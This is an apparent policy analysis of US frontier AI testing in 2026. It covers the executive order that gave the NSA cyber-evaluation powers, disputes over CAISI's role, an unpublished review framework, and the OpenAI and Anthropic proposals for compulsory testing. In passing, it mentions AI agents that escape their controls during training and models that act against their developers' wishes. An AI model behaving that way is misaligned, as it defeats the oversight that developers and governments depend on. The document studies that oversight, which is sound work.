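On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than CAISI, the main role in judging how well new models can hack. The NSA is the part of the Defense Department that spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks. None of the leading developers seems to have asked publicly for this change.

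Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. That date appears under his signature in the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, reported the signing that same day. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, implies 1 June, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, gives 3 June.

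### How the process works

Much of the order concerns defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a process for assessing them.

The process begins with a classified benchmark that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", on which the agencies set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model reaches the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the War Department. NIST has a say in designing the process, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI.

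A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, who are meant to use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might use it to find security flaws in its own network before criminals get the same model.

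The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Press accounts usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms. The order doesn't specify what should happen if a model does alarmingly well on the benchmark.

Nothing in section 3 of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the restriction applies only to that section, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

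The NSA will build its benchmark whether or not companies want it to, and can run it on any model already on sale. In that sense, companies cannot opt out of the agency's oversight, as Breaking Defense (2026) wrote. But the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model.

### The argument inside the administration

The order was largely a response to Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials that spring. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the national cyber director's office had met technology companies and trade groups about the problem. The office was also discussing whether the Pentagon should lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government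 to see new models first but not to block them.

Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) describes a dispute between the Commerce Department and national security aides that one person called a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* identifies a third faction, aides who sided with the industry. The security aides were evidently ahead by the second half of May, since Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the NSA might handle classified tests of unreleased models.

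Trump planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The most significant later change was to the review window. The draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, which industry representatives had argued would delay their products (EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*).

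Pompilio notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Submission was already voluntary in the draft, and the NSA kept its role in the final order, so the shorter window was probably the main thing the companies gained by objecting.

Testers can learn a good deal about a model in thirty days. The British and American institutes published preliminary results from cyber tests of Kimi K3 a week after its release. But thirty days may be too short for testers to find a serious weakness, wait for the developer to fix it, and then test the fix. That process was the most useful part of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025.

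### The block on Mythos and Fable and the delay of GPT-5.6

The administration could hold back a model without the order. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Officials then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before allowing them back on the market. Export controls can also stop domestic sales, presumably because a company that sells access online cannot easily exclude every foreign user.

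CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before the block, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Fall was not among the seven officials who took part in the first discussions, according to Politico reporting cited by Transformer. Those officials included the national cyber director, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the commerce secretary and the Commerce official in charge of export controls. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access.

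Officials may have given CAISI's results some weight when deciding, but the government has not published a test result that explains why the block began or ended.

The administration next asked OpenAI to slow a release while government reviews caught up, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), and GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July after OpenAI worked closely with the government. Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. By then, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had described the administration's approach as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules".

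These episodes affect how voluntary the new process is in practice. The Next Web points out that a company can decline to take part without penalty, which is formally correct. But a developer that had watched Anthropic lose two products in June would have good reason to fear refusing a review in August.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the June halt on CAISI's public assessments in a letter to the national cyber director and the science adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). He argued that published findings help other researchers improve their tests, and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about flaws in DeepSeek's models. A classified benchmark cannot inform outside researchers or businesses in this way.

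### What each developer asked for

Few developers publicly took sides between CAISI and the NSA. The table shows what developers had asked for before the order and what they did afterwards.

| Developer | Before the order | From June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary tests through a Commerce Department office, on secure federal premises | Asked officials to keep CAISI's power intact and give it more money; proposed compulsory tests without a power to block |
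| Anthropic | Keep the institute in Commerce, with NIST, the military and intelligence agencies designing tests together; classified computers for testers | Commented on the draft framework |
| Google | Voluntary tests led by Commerce and NIST, on a narrow set of risks | Commented on the draft framework; gave officials early access to a cyber model |
| Microsoft | Joint work with CAISI on test methods | Attended the framework briefing |
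| Meta | No known request about the tester | Said it hoped to sign a testing agreement |
| xAI | Signed a testing agreement with CAISI | No known request about the tester |

OpenAI came closest to taking CAISI's side, because it defended the center while the White House was restricting it. But in 2025 it had also asked the government to share classified intelligence, so it did not oppose secrecy in general. Anthropic's 2025 request for a civilian institute that works with the security agencies is hard to reconcile with an order that makes NIST a consultant to the NSA.

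There is less evidence on the length of access. The objection to 90 days came from unnamed industry representatives, and no developer seems to have published a number of its own. There is more evidence on whether testing should be compulsory. According to The Next Web, Altman told Congress in 2026 that he preferred funding testing infrastructure to creating a formal approval system. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June is compatible with this, since a company can accept compulsory tests and still oppose approvals.

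The national cyber director's office also reportedly sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the draft framework that the order required, and the companies jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Those edits are not public. They would be better evidence of what the firms wanted than anything in the table, because a company can be blunter in a private draft than in a press statement.

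### Whether civilian testing is less likely to become licensing

The case for CAISI starts with the secrecy of the NSA's benchmark. A developer that doesn't know the threshold has to ask the government whether its model is covered. It will then be reluctant to launch before it gets an answer or, if the answer is yes, to refuse the 30 days of access, even without an order from any official. After a few rounds of this, investors and customers may come to treat the NSA's review as a condition of release, and the developer will in effect need a permit. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*).

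With open methods, a developer could run the same tests itself and know roughly how its models would perform. If it thought a tester had made a mistake, it could publish its own results and let others judge. CAISI also has no regulatory powers of its own.

I think this argument is right about secrecy but weaker about civilian control. Commerce, the department that contains CAISI, blocked Mythos and Fable using an ordinary legal power. The draft Great American AI Act would also have had CAISI license private auditors. A civilian tester can be quite close to a regulator, and some people prefer a civilian tester for that reason. Lori Trahan, who sponsors binding federal rules, said that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). She wants oversight to be public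 and doesn't expect that to weaken it.

A bill that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November provides some evidence for the worry about the NSA. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, though they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill, introduced within six months of the order, would turn a voluntary 30-day review into something close to a licence. But the Commerce Department would write the regulations, so the bill is also an example of civilian and security agencies sharing the job.

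The main arguments for testing by the security agencies are their knowledge of cyberattacks and their ability to keep tests secret. The NSA knows how foreign governments attack American networks and can compare a model's methods with theirs. If it published its hardest test problems, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and attackers might learn from them too. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that can hack, though he also wanted a role for Commerce (Nextgov/FCW).

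These are good reasons for the NSA to take part, but they don't establish that it should be in charge, because NSA specialists had already helped the American institute test o1 in 2024 without running the evaluation. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems to gather intelligence, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. When the agency asks for a model, a developer might reasonably wonder whether it wants to assess the danger or use the model itself.

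The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem. The NSA's director both oversees the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Outside checks would add a step to a 30-day process, but the NSA could keep its classified tests and its final decision. This seems a better compromise than choosing one agency over the other.

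### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline, but companies outside the process had little idea what was in it. An official said that even unclassified material was not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

The next day, officials briefed a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. People who knew about the meetings described some of the terms to reporters, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

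- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework has no clear definition of either.
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several offices take part in the review, so no single agency runs it.
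- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to their public form, not early versions.

The definition differs from the one in the order, which depends on cyber capabilities alone and makes no exception for open models. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would be an improvement. The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open models than for any others. Mitchell reports that officials told companies they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

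Asking for near-final models also leaves developers less time to change them, though it makes the results more relevant because the tester sees what the public will get. The leaked terms don't make clear whether developers must supply versions with reduced safeguards.

The framework was still unpublished by 10 September. The order doesn't require publication, and the White House gave no full explanation. Classification accounts for only part of the secrecy, because only the benchmark and threshold are classified. Officials may have wanted to keep outsiders from arguing over the terms, or to keep the terms easy to change, but this is guesswork.

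Semafor reported concern that firms without a briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the terms. According to Axios, many companies with less advanced models also seemed likely to be left out, and they could not tell how much better a model would have to become before the rules applied to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for CAISI in 2024, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook" (Nolan).

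Allies had the same difficulty, as it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That uncertainty may help explain why British testers had to wait that September. Under the order, the US government sees a covered model before its partners do, and a request to withhold models from Britain until the American review was complete follows the same sequence.

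### Changes by December

Six months after Trump signed the order, it had not produced a formal licensing system, and there was no sign that the White House had published the framework. The rivalry between the two testers had eased somewhat. In the autumn CAISI, under its new name, worked with the NSA and CISA on ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The practices are public, so the agencies can evidently cooperate without keeping everything secret.

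CAISI had also moved closer to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped the connection would bring it more prominence and perhaps more money (ABC News). With the president's attention, CAISI might finally influence decisions like the one on Mythos, but people would trust its findings less if they suspected the White House had edited them.

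Meanwhile, the administration was giving more of the checking to the companies. Six of them had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December officials met the signatories, who included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to set dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These auditors would be a third kind of tester and, unlike CAISI or the NSA, would work for the company whose models they examine.

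## OpenAI's proposal for compulsory tests without a power to block

On 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a nine-page blueprint for federal AI law dated 2 June. OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models, but to give the center no power to stop a release. The blueprint is much more specific about the center than the company's March 2025 submission. On 18 June, Khan, of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, published a critique of it provision by provision.

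### Building up the center

OpenAI wanted Congress to strengthen CAISI before giving it new duties. It proposed making the center permanent by statute, with enough money to evaluate models, write standards, certify private assessors and work with security agencies and foreign partners. The proposal goes further than the bill Obernolte introduced two weeks later, which would codify the center for only five years. OpenAI did not specify an amount of funding. But according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), Sam Altman was in Washington that day to ask Congress for more testing money for the Commerce Department, and OpenAI wanted the department to add scientists who specialize in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

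The center's director would report directly to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. This would make it harder for officials to leave the director out of important decisions, as they did later that month when they first discussed Mythos and Fable. It would not make the center more independent, though, because the director would answer to someone with a stronger political interest in the results. OpenAI also proposed no fixed term for the director and no protection against dismissal, although the White House had removed Collin Burns after four days that April.

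OpenAI also proposed giving CAISI hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department program that subsidizes semiconductor factories. The aim was to let CAISI recruit quickly and pay competitively, and to let AI researchers serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. Khan thinks these powers would speed up hiring but not close the pay gap with industry. She also notes that OpenAI proposed no recusal rules or cooling-off periods. Such rules seem essential if an OpenAI engineer could spend two years testing Anthropic's unreleased models and then return to OpenAI.

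For classified tests, CAISI would have its own secure computers or use those of another agency or a commercial provider. Security agencies would have to immediately provide staff and data on cyber and CBRN threats. The NSA would therefore assist CAISI, the reverse of their roles in Trump's order. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that CAISI could already do sophisticated testing and had a relationship with the leading companies. *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (Politico, 2026) adds that the NSA had no such relationship.

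This cooperation may be hard to arrange. Khan points out that the necessary clearances and data-sharing channels do not yet exist in usable form. She suspects that getting classified knowledge to the testers could be a bigger problem than gathering it.

### How the compulsory evaluation would work

The procedure in the blueprint has six steps:

1. The requirement begins once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity".
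2. A developer submits each of its most capable models before public release. Later versions need another evaluation only if they cross a set threshold.
3. CAISI tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and assesses the risk of the product as people would use it.
4. CAISI recommends ways to reduce the risk, but neither approves nor blocks the release.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
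6. If CAISI misses a deadline set by statute, the developer may release the model without penalty.

OpenAI had a sensible reason for the first step. If Congress imposed the requirement tomorrow, CAISI, with a budget of about $15 million, would have to rush the tests or keep every developer waiting. But OpenAI did not suggest who would decide that CAISI was ready. If Congress left that to the commerce secretary, a secretary who disliked the requirement could postpone it indefinitely by never declaring CAISI ready. The requirement would be harder to postpone if the statute set a start date and provided funding.

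The second step depends on a definition that OpenAI did not provide. Khan complains that OpenAI also left "severe risk" undefined, although several of the other duties rely on the term. As a warning, she cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Setting the threshold for testing too low would impose an expensive procedure on a startup just as it began to compete with OpenAI, while setting it too high might allow a dangerous model to escape testing.

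OpenAI's list of risks is longer than the one in CAISI's May agreements. It includes recursive self-improvement and loss of control as well as cyber and CBRN threats, so CAISI would have to examine whether a model might act against its developer's wishes. Khan still calls the scope narrow because it omits privacy, discrimination and fraud, which have motivated most AI regulation. The scope would also be hard to administer, because there is no accepted way to measure either of the two added risks.

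#### The missed-deadline rule

OpenAI did not propose a length for the deadline, but it listed acceptable reasons for missing it: "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". "Other constraints" could cover almost anything, including a delay the developer caused by handing over a faulty test version, like the early version of o1 in 2024. A statute could solve this by starting the deadline period only when CAISI has a working model.

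The more serious problem is that CAISI may not have the capacity to test every model in time. Suppose it can test two models at a time, each test takes the whole period allowed, and four developers submit models in the same week. Two of the four could then be released untested, and nothing in OpenAI's proposal ensures that those would be the two least worrying. An administration could also achieve much the same effect as repealing the requirement by cutting CAISI's staff. Khan concludes that the rule "inverts the usual precautionary logic", because a model is released if CAISI is too busy to test it.

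OpenAI also has a strong case. Without a deadline, CAISI could block a model by never finishing the test, which would give it a veto that Congress never voted for. Even the much stricter Gottheimer and Lawler bill lets a developer go ahead if the government is late.

However, that bill also allows the government one 30-day extension. Khan suggests either a similar time-limited extension in place of automatic permission or funding that keeps pace with the number of tests. An extension seems clearly better than OpenAI's rule. It would delay a developer by a few weeks at most, and CAISI could use the time to finish testing the most dangerous models first.

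### Private assessors and recursive self-improvement

The government learns little from a pre-release test about what a developer does with a model in its own laboratories. This matters especially for recursive self-improvement, which would happen while a company was building its models, possibly long before it released any of them. OpenAI called recursive self-improvement potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade and wanted CAISI to treat measuring it as urgent.

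Developers above a certain level of capability would undergo periodic technical assessments by private organizations certified by CAISI. The assessors would look first at progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful models in internal use, the security of model weights, and internal monitoring. OpenAI also proposed separate annual audits, in which an outside firm would check whether a developer was complying with safety requirements and its own safety framework. Because few assessment organizations exist today, CAISI could give grants to new ones.

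CAISI would first work with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners to develop methods for measuring recursive self-improvement. Developers would share their own measurements with CAISI, and certified assessors would periodically check them using CAISI's methods. CAISI would then advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping up.

Khan objects that the companies would help design the measure the government uses to judge them, and would supply the data. CAISI would be the official author, but she argues that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". She thinks this would give the industry more lasting influence than the wording of the statute. Suppose, for example, that the measure is the share of a company's research tasks that AI systems complete without human help. If the developers persuade CAISI to count a task as human work whenever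 an engineer approves the result, the score could fall sharply without any change in the research.

She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' advice, because they have much of the expertise. Her remedy is for CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final decision on their content. That seems right, since it is hard to see how officials could measure automated AI research without asking the people who do it.

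Khan also questions whether private assessors are needed. The government uses them to check cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to handle. She argues that since there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, probably sooner and without the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own examiner. She would accept a mixture of the two if the number of assessments grew. The best practical argument for private assessors may be that developers would presumably pay them, while Congress would have to fund more government testers.

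### The link to federal procurement

OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier AI systems on government-owned equipment unless the systems have undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". In sensitive settings, agencies also could not buy third-party products that rely on unevaluated frontier models. For example, a firm that built a document-search tool on another company's model would have to check whether the model had been evaluated before selling the tool to an intelligence agency.

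The blueprint only requires systems to undergo an evaluation, although CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) describes this as a rule that they must pass one. On a literal reading, China's GLM-5.2 might qualify because CAISI tested its capabilities and safeguards in July, although OpenAI surely did not intend that. The rule would not stop an agency from buying a system after a bad result, but the agency could still read the results and refuse to buy.

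The procurement rule would partly offset the missed-deadline rule. If CAISI missed its deadline, a developer could release its model unevaluated but could not sell it to agencies until someone completed an evaluation, which would give the developer a commercial reason to keep cooperating. But this restriction looks like a penalty, and OpenAI had promised that developers could release a model "without penalty" if CAISI was late. Congress would have to decide whether the restriction or the promise takes priority.

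Khan considers procurement one of the more enforceable parts of the proposal, because the government controls its own purchases and needs no new authority to restrict them. She also worries that agencies would buy from a short list of established companies. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CSO Online, objects more broadly that under compliance-heavy rules, large developers help write the thresholds and audit templates that smaller ones inherit. He calls the result "a moat dressed as maturity". The procurement rule would have almost no effect on a company with no federal customers.

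### Whether "mandatory" is the right word

The compulsory parts of the proposal are the steps before and after the release decision:

| Step | Compulsory for the developer? | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a covered model | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Presumably "enforceable consequences", which OpenAI did not specify |
| Waiting for the result | Only until the deadline | The developer may release the model |
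| Following CAISI's recommendations | No | The developer explains its response |
| Publishing the findings and response | Yes | "Enforceable consequences", again unspecified |
| Holding back a model that did badly | No | Possible liability if severe harm follows |

Developers would therefore have to take the test but not act on the results, which makes the word "mandatory" partly misleading. Khan writes that the word "quietly becomes closer to 'advisory'", and compares the arrangement to a government red team attached to a disclosure requirement. Gogia calls it "an evidence-producing regime" that would make developers easier to understand but not necessarily more accountable.

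Both descriptions are fair, but a duty to publish would still change a good deal. Under the present agreements, a developer chooses which CAISI findings to mention in its own documents, and in June 2026 the administration could tell the center to stop publishing assessments. Under the blueprint, a company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to disclose that publicly. Customers might hesitate, and if the model later contributed to serious harm, the published warning would probably be useful evidence in court. OpenAI said liability law should not give companies "blanket safe harbors".

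How much pressure this created would depend on details OpenAI left open. It did not say whether the developer must publish before the release or could wait months, or whether CAISI could publish its own account if the developer's was misleading. OpenAI also wanted companies to publish separate safety reports, from which they could withhold information to protect security and trade secrets. Khan thinks these exceptions are broad enough to hide almost anything, and wants developers to file an uncensored version with a regulator. The same precaution would make sense for CAISI's findings.

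The proposal is similarly vague about liability. Khan notes that a statute would have to establish who can sue, what standard of care applies, and whether following the framework protects a company or only counts in its favour. Even clear rules would not help much with the gravest risks. The lack of a power to block is hardest to defend for harms such as the release of a pathogen, which neither a disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo.

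### The defence of a tester without a veto

OpenAI wanted to avoid "a single institutional gatekeeper", and proposed that developers remain free to show their models to other outside testers before or during CAISI's review. Khan acknowledges that keeping a single government censor from deciding whether a company can release a model is a legitimate liberal aim, although it removes the only power to block a release. An official who could block a model for being dangerous might be tempted to block one whose answers the president disliked.

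The bottleneck argument is more practical. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi writes that a test with a time limit and no automatic veto is hard to oppose, because it gives developers useful information without slowing them down much. He quotes Dean Ball, who had been puzzled by OpenAI's 2025 proposal but found this one reasonable. Ball argued that if a civilian agency did the tests, mostly without classification, they would not turn into a licensing regime. (OpenAI has since hired Ball, according to a New York Post report relayed by SmarterX.) Ball's argument fits the published findings better than it fits the rest of the plan, because OpenAI also wanted CAISI to have classified computers and data.

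It is less clear what the defenders expect to happen after an alarming result. thezvi predicts that if the warning is strong enough, the president and the security agencies will act whether or not a law authorizes them to, and the major developers will heed the warning.

Events that month supported him. The government delayed GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to limit it to a small group of partners. *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, a report in The Decoder citing The Information, says Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI had already shared its plan with senior officials, but the commerce secretary still phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies.

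OpenAI said that such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. In July, Lehane (2026) concluded from this, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that the country needed a "consistent and repeatable approach" to testing.

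The episode weakens the case for a law that gives no one a veto. Even if the statute gave CAISI no veto, the rest of the government could still exercise one through export controls or informal pressure on developers. Developers might then face an unpredictable informal veto without the published standard, time limit or right of appeal that a formal one could include.

Developers are more candid with a tester that cannot punish them, which is still a good reason not to give CAISI a veto. But Congress could give that power to another official and require that official to consider CAISI's findings. OpenAI did not propose this, nor did it specify in the blueprint who should act if CAISI finds a model too dangerous to release.

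### OpenAI's change from voluntary to compulsory tests

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed "purely voluntary and optional" testing in return for relief from state law. By June 2026 it wanted compulsory testing of developers' best models, together with federal duties modeled on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It still wanted preemption of state law once the federal framework was in place. Like the old proposal, the new one included federal leadership and secure facilities and set no standard that models had to meet. Developers would remain free to decide whether to release their models after testing.

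OpenAI did not discuss the 2025 offer in the blueprint, so its reasons for the change must be inferred from its case for the new policy. It wrote that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments" if advanced AI is to benefit everyone, and that democratic governments should set the rules. It also reported early signs of recursive self-improvement, which it expected to increase competition between developers. Lehane told reporters that OpenAI wanted compulsory evaluations because it did not think "any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally". In July, he added that CAISI could help prevent harm, so that the country would rely less on holding companies accountable afterwards.

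These are good reasons for compulsory tests, but they fit badly with the rest of the proposal. If no company should decide alone whether its model needs testing, it is odd to let a company decide alone whether to release a model that tested badly. If a developer ignored CAISI's advice, the public would also be left with accountability after the fact, which Lehane wanted to rely on less.

Lehane answered that it was too early for approvals. He told reporters that any stricter rules would have to wait until a system of evaluations was working, according to *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI*. He also expected the relationship between government and developers to change as models improved, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). OpenAI therefore left room for a veto later. This position is reasonable while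 CAISI's tests are too immature to justify blocking a product, but OpenAI named no test result or date that would lead it to reconsider.

The company also had commercial reasons to prefer this design. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed releases or forced changes to products. Compulsory tests without a veto carry less of that risk than licensing. They would also apply to competitors such as Meta, which had no testing agreement with CAISI. OpenAI made the proposal while officials were still working out the details of the executive order, which gave it a chance to influence the government's process.

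OpenAI's stated reasons may still have been sincere. It said it would comply with the voluntary order in the meantime (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*), and in September it was still asking Congress for mandatory rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). But the proposal would have required fairly little of OpenAI itself. The company had been giving CAISI models before release since 2024, so the main new burden would have been publishing the center's findings.

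## Anthropic's proposal for compulsory tests with a power to block

On 10 June 2026, a week after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a stricter federal law in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in support the same day. Both companies wanted compulsory tests, but Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The proposal also went well beyond what Anthropic had asked for in 2024 and 2025.

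### Anthropic's positions from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic first asked for compulsory outside tests in 2023, when a Commerce Department agency was collecting views on how to hold AI developers accountable. In *Charting a path to AI accountability*, it recommended requiring external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, before developers release advanced models. NIST or independent researchers could do this work. Anthropic also wanted government-funded research to establish a risk threshold. If a model exceeded it and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would halt deployment and notify regulators, though Anthropic left it unclear who would enforce the halt.

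It gave a fuller account in Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). Anthropic already had its own policy of testing models before release, but considered this insufficient because it relied on the decisions of a single company. It expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement for releasing models widely. It suggested two stages:

- Developers would first run a fast, automated test designed to miss as few dangers as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
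- Human experts would then examine only the models that the first test had flagged.

Companies would practise the tests before they became compulsory. Private firms and universities would do most of the testing, and governments would run a few tests, mainly on national security. Anthropic asked for more money for NIST and the US AI Safety Institute to support this. It wanted a "minimal viable policy", because regulations are hard to remove.

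Anthropic was much warier when California proposed enforcement powers in SB 1047. Anthropic (2024) told a legislative committee in July that it did not support the bill as written. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. It wanted to remove the bill's new regulatory office, which it thought would lack experience of building frontier models and might act on a "political agenda". It preferred to let developers write their own safety plans, and to make them share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It would still let the state act early against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety".

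By August the legislature had amended the bill and Anthropic viewed it more favourably, but still called the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred "a vector for overreach". It thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had established best practices. That autumn, in *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and called for enforceable but flexible rules.

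Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, was mostly about disclosure. Anthropic asked for a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and test summaries, and prohibiting them from lying about whether they followed the plans. It called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic still supported voluntary government testing, but it did not ask for a law making outside tests compulsory.

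### The reason for the change

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributes the earlier caution to uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have required a lot of pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Transparency would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write more precise rules.

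Amodei argues that Mythos Preview supplied much of this evidence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as his essay, reports that the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei thinks biological risks may soon follow, and perhaps risks from models acting on their own, so he concludes that transparency is no longer enough.

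Mythos is good evidence that the cyber risk is real, and Amodei shows that the need for testing has grown, but he does not show that the tests are ready. That leaves Anthropic's 2025 objection unanswered. If evaluation methods still go out of date within months, a law that relies on them may work badly, however serious the danger is.

Politics also influenced the timing. Amodei writes that transparency laws and similar measures "have felt like all that was possible", and that policymakers have since become unusually open to action. Anthropic therefore based its earlier requests partly on what it thought it could get.

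The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic had filed a draft for a share offering that month and had just released Claude Fable 5. Such a company might not want a regulator that could withdraw its newest product. But Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The proposal is consistent with both points, so the share offering is weak evidence of whether Amodei was sincere.

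### Whom the rules would cover

The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed applies only to developers that meet two conditions. They must develop models that take more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train. They must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For scale, 10,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations.

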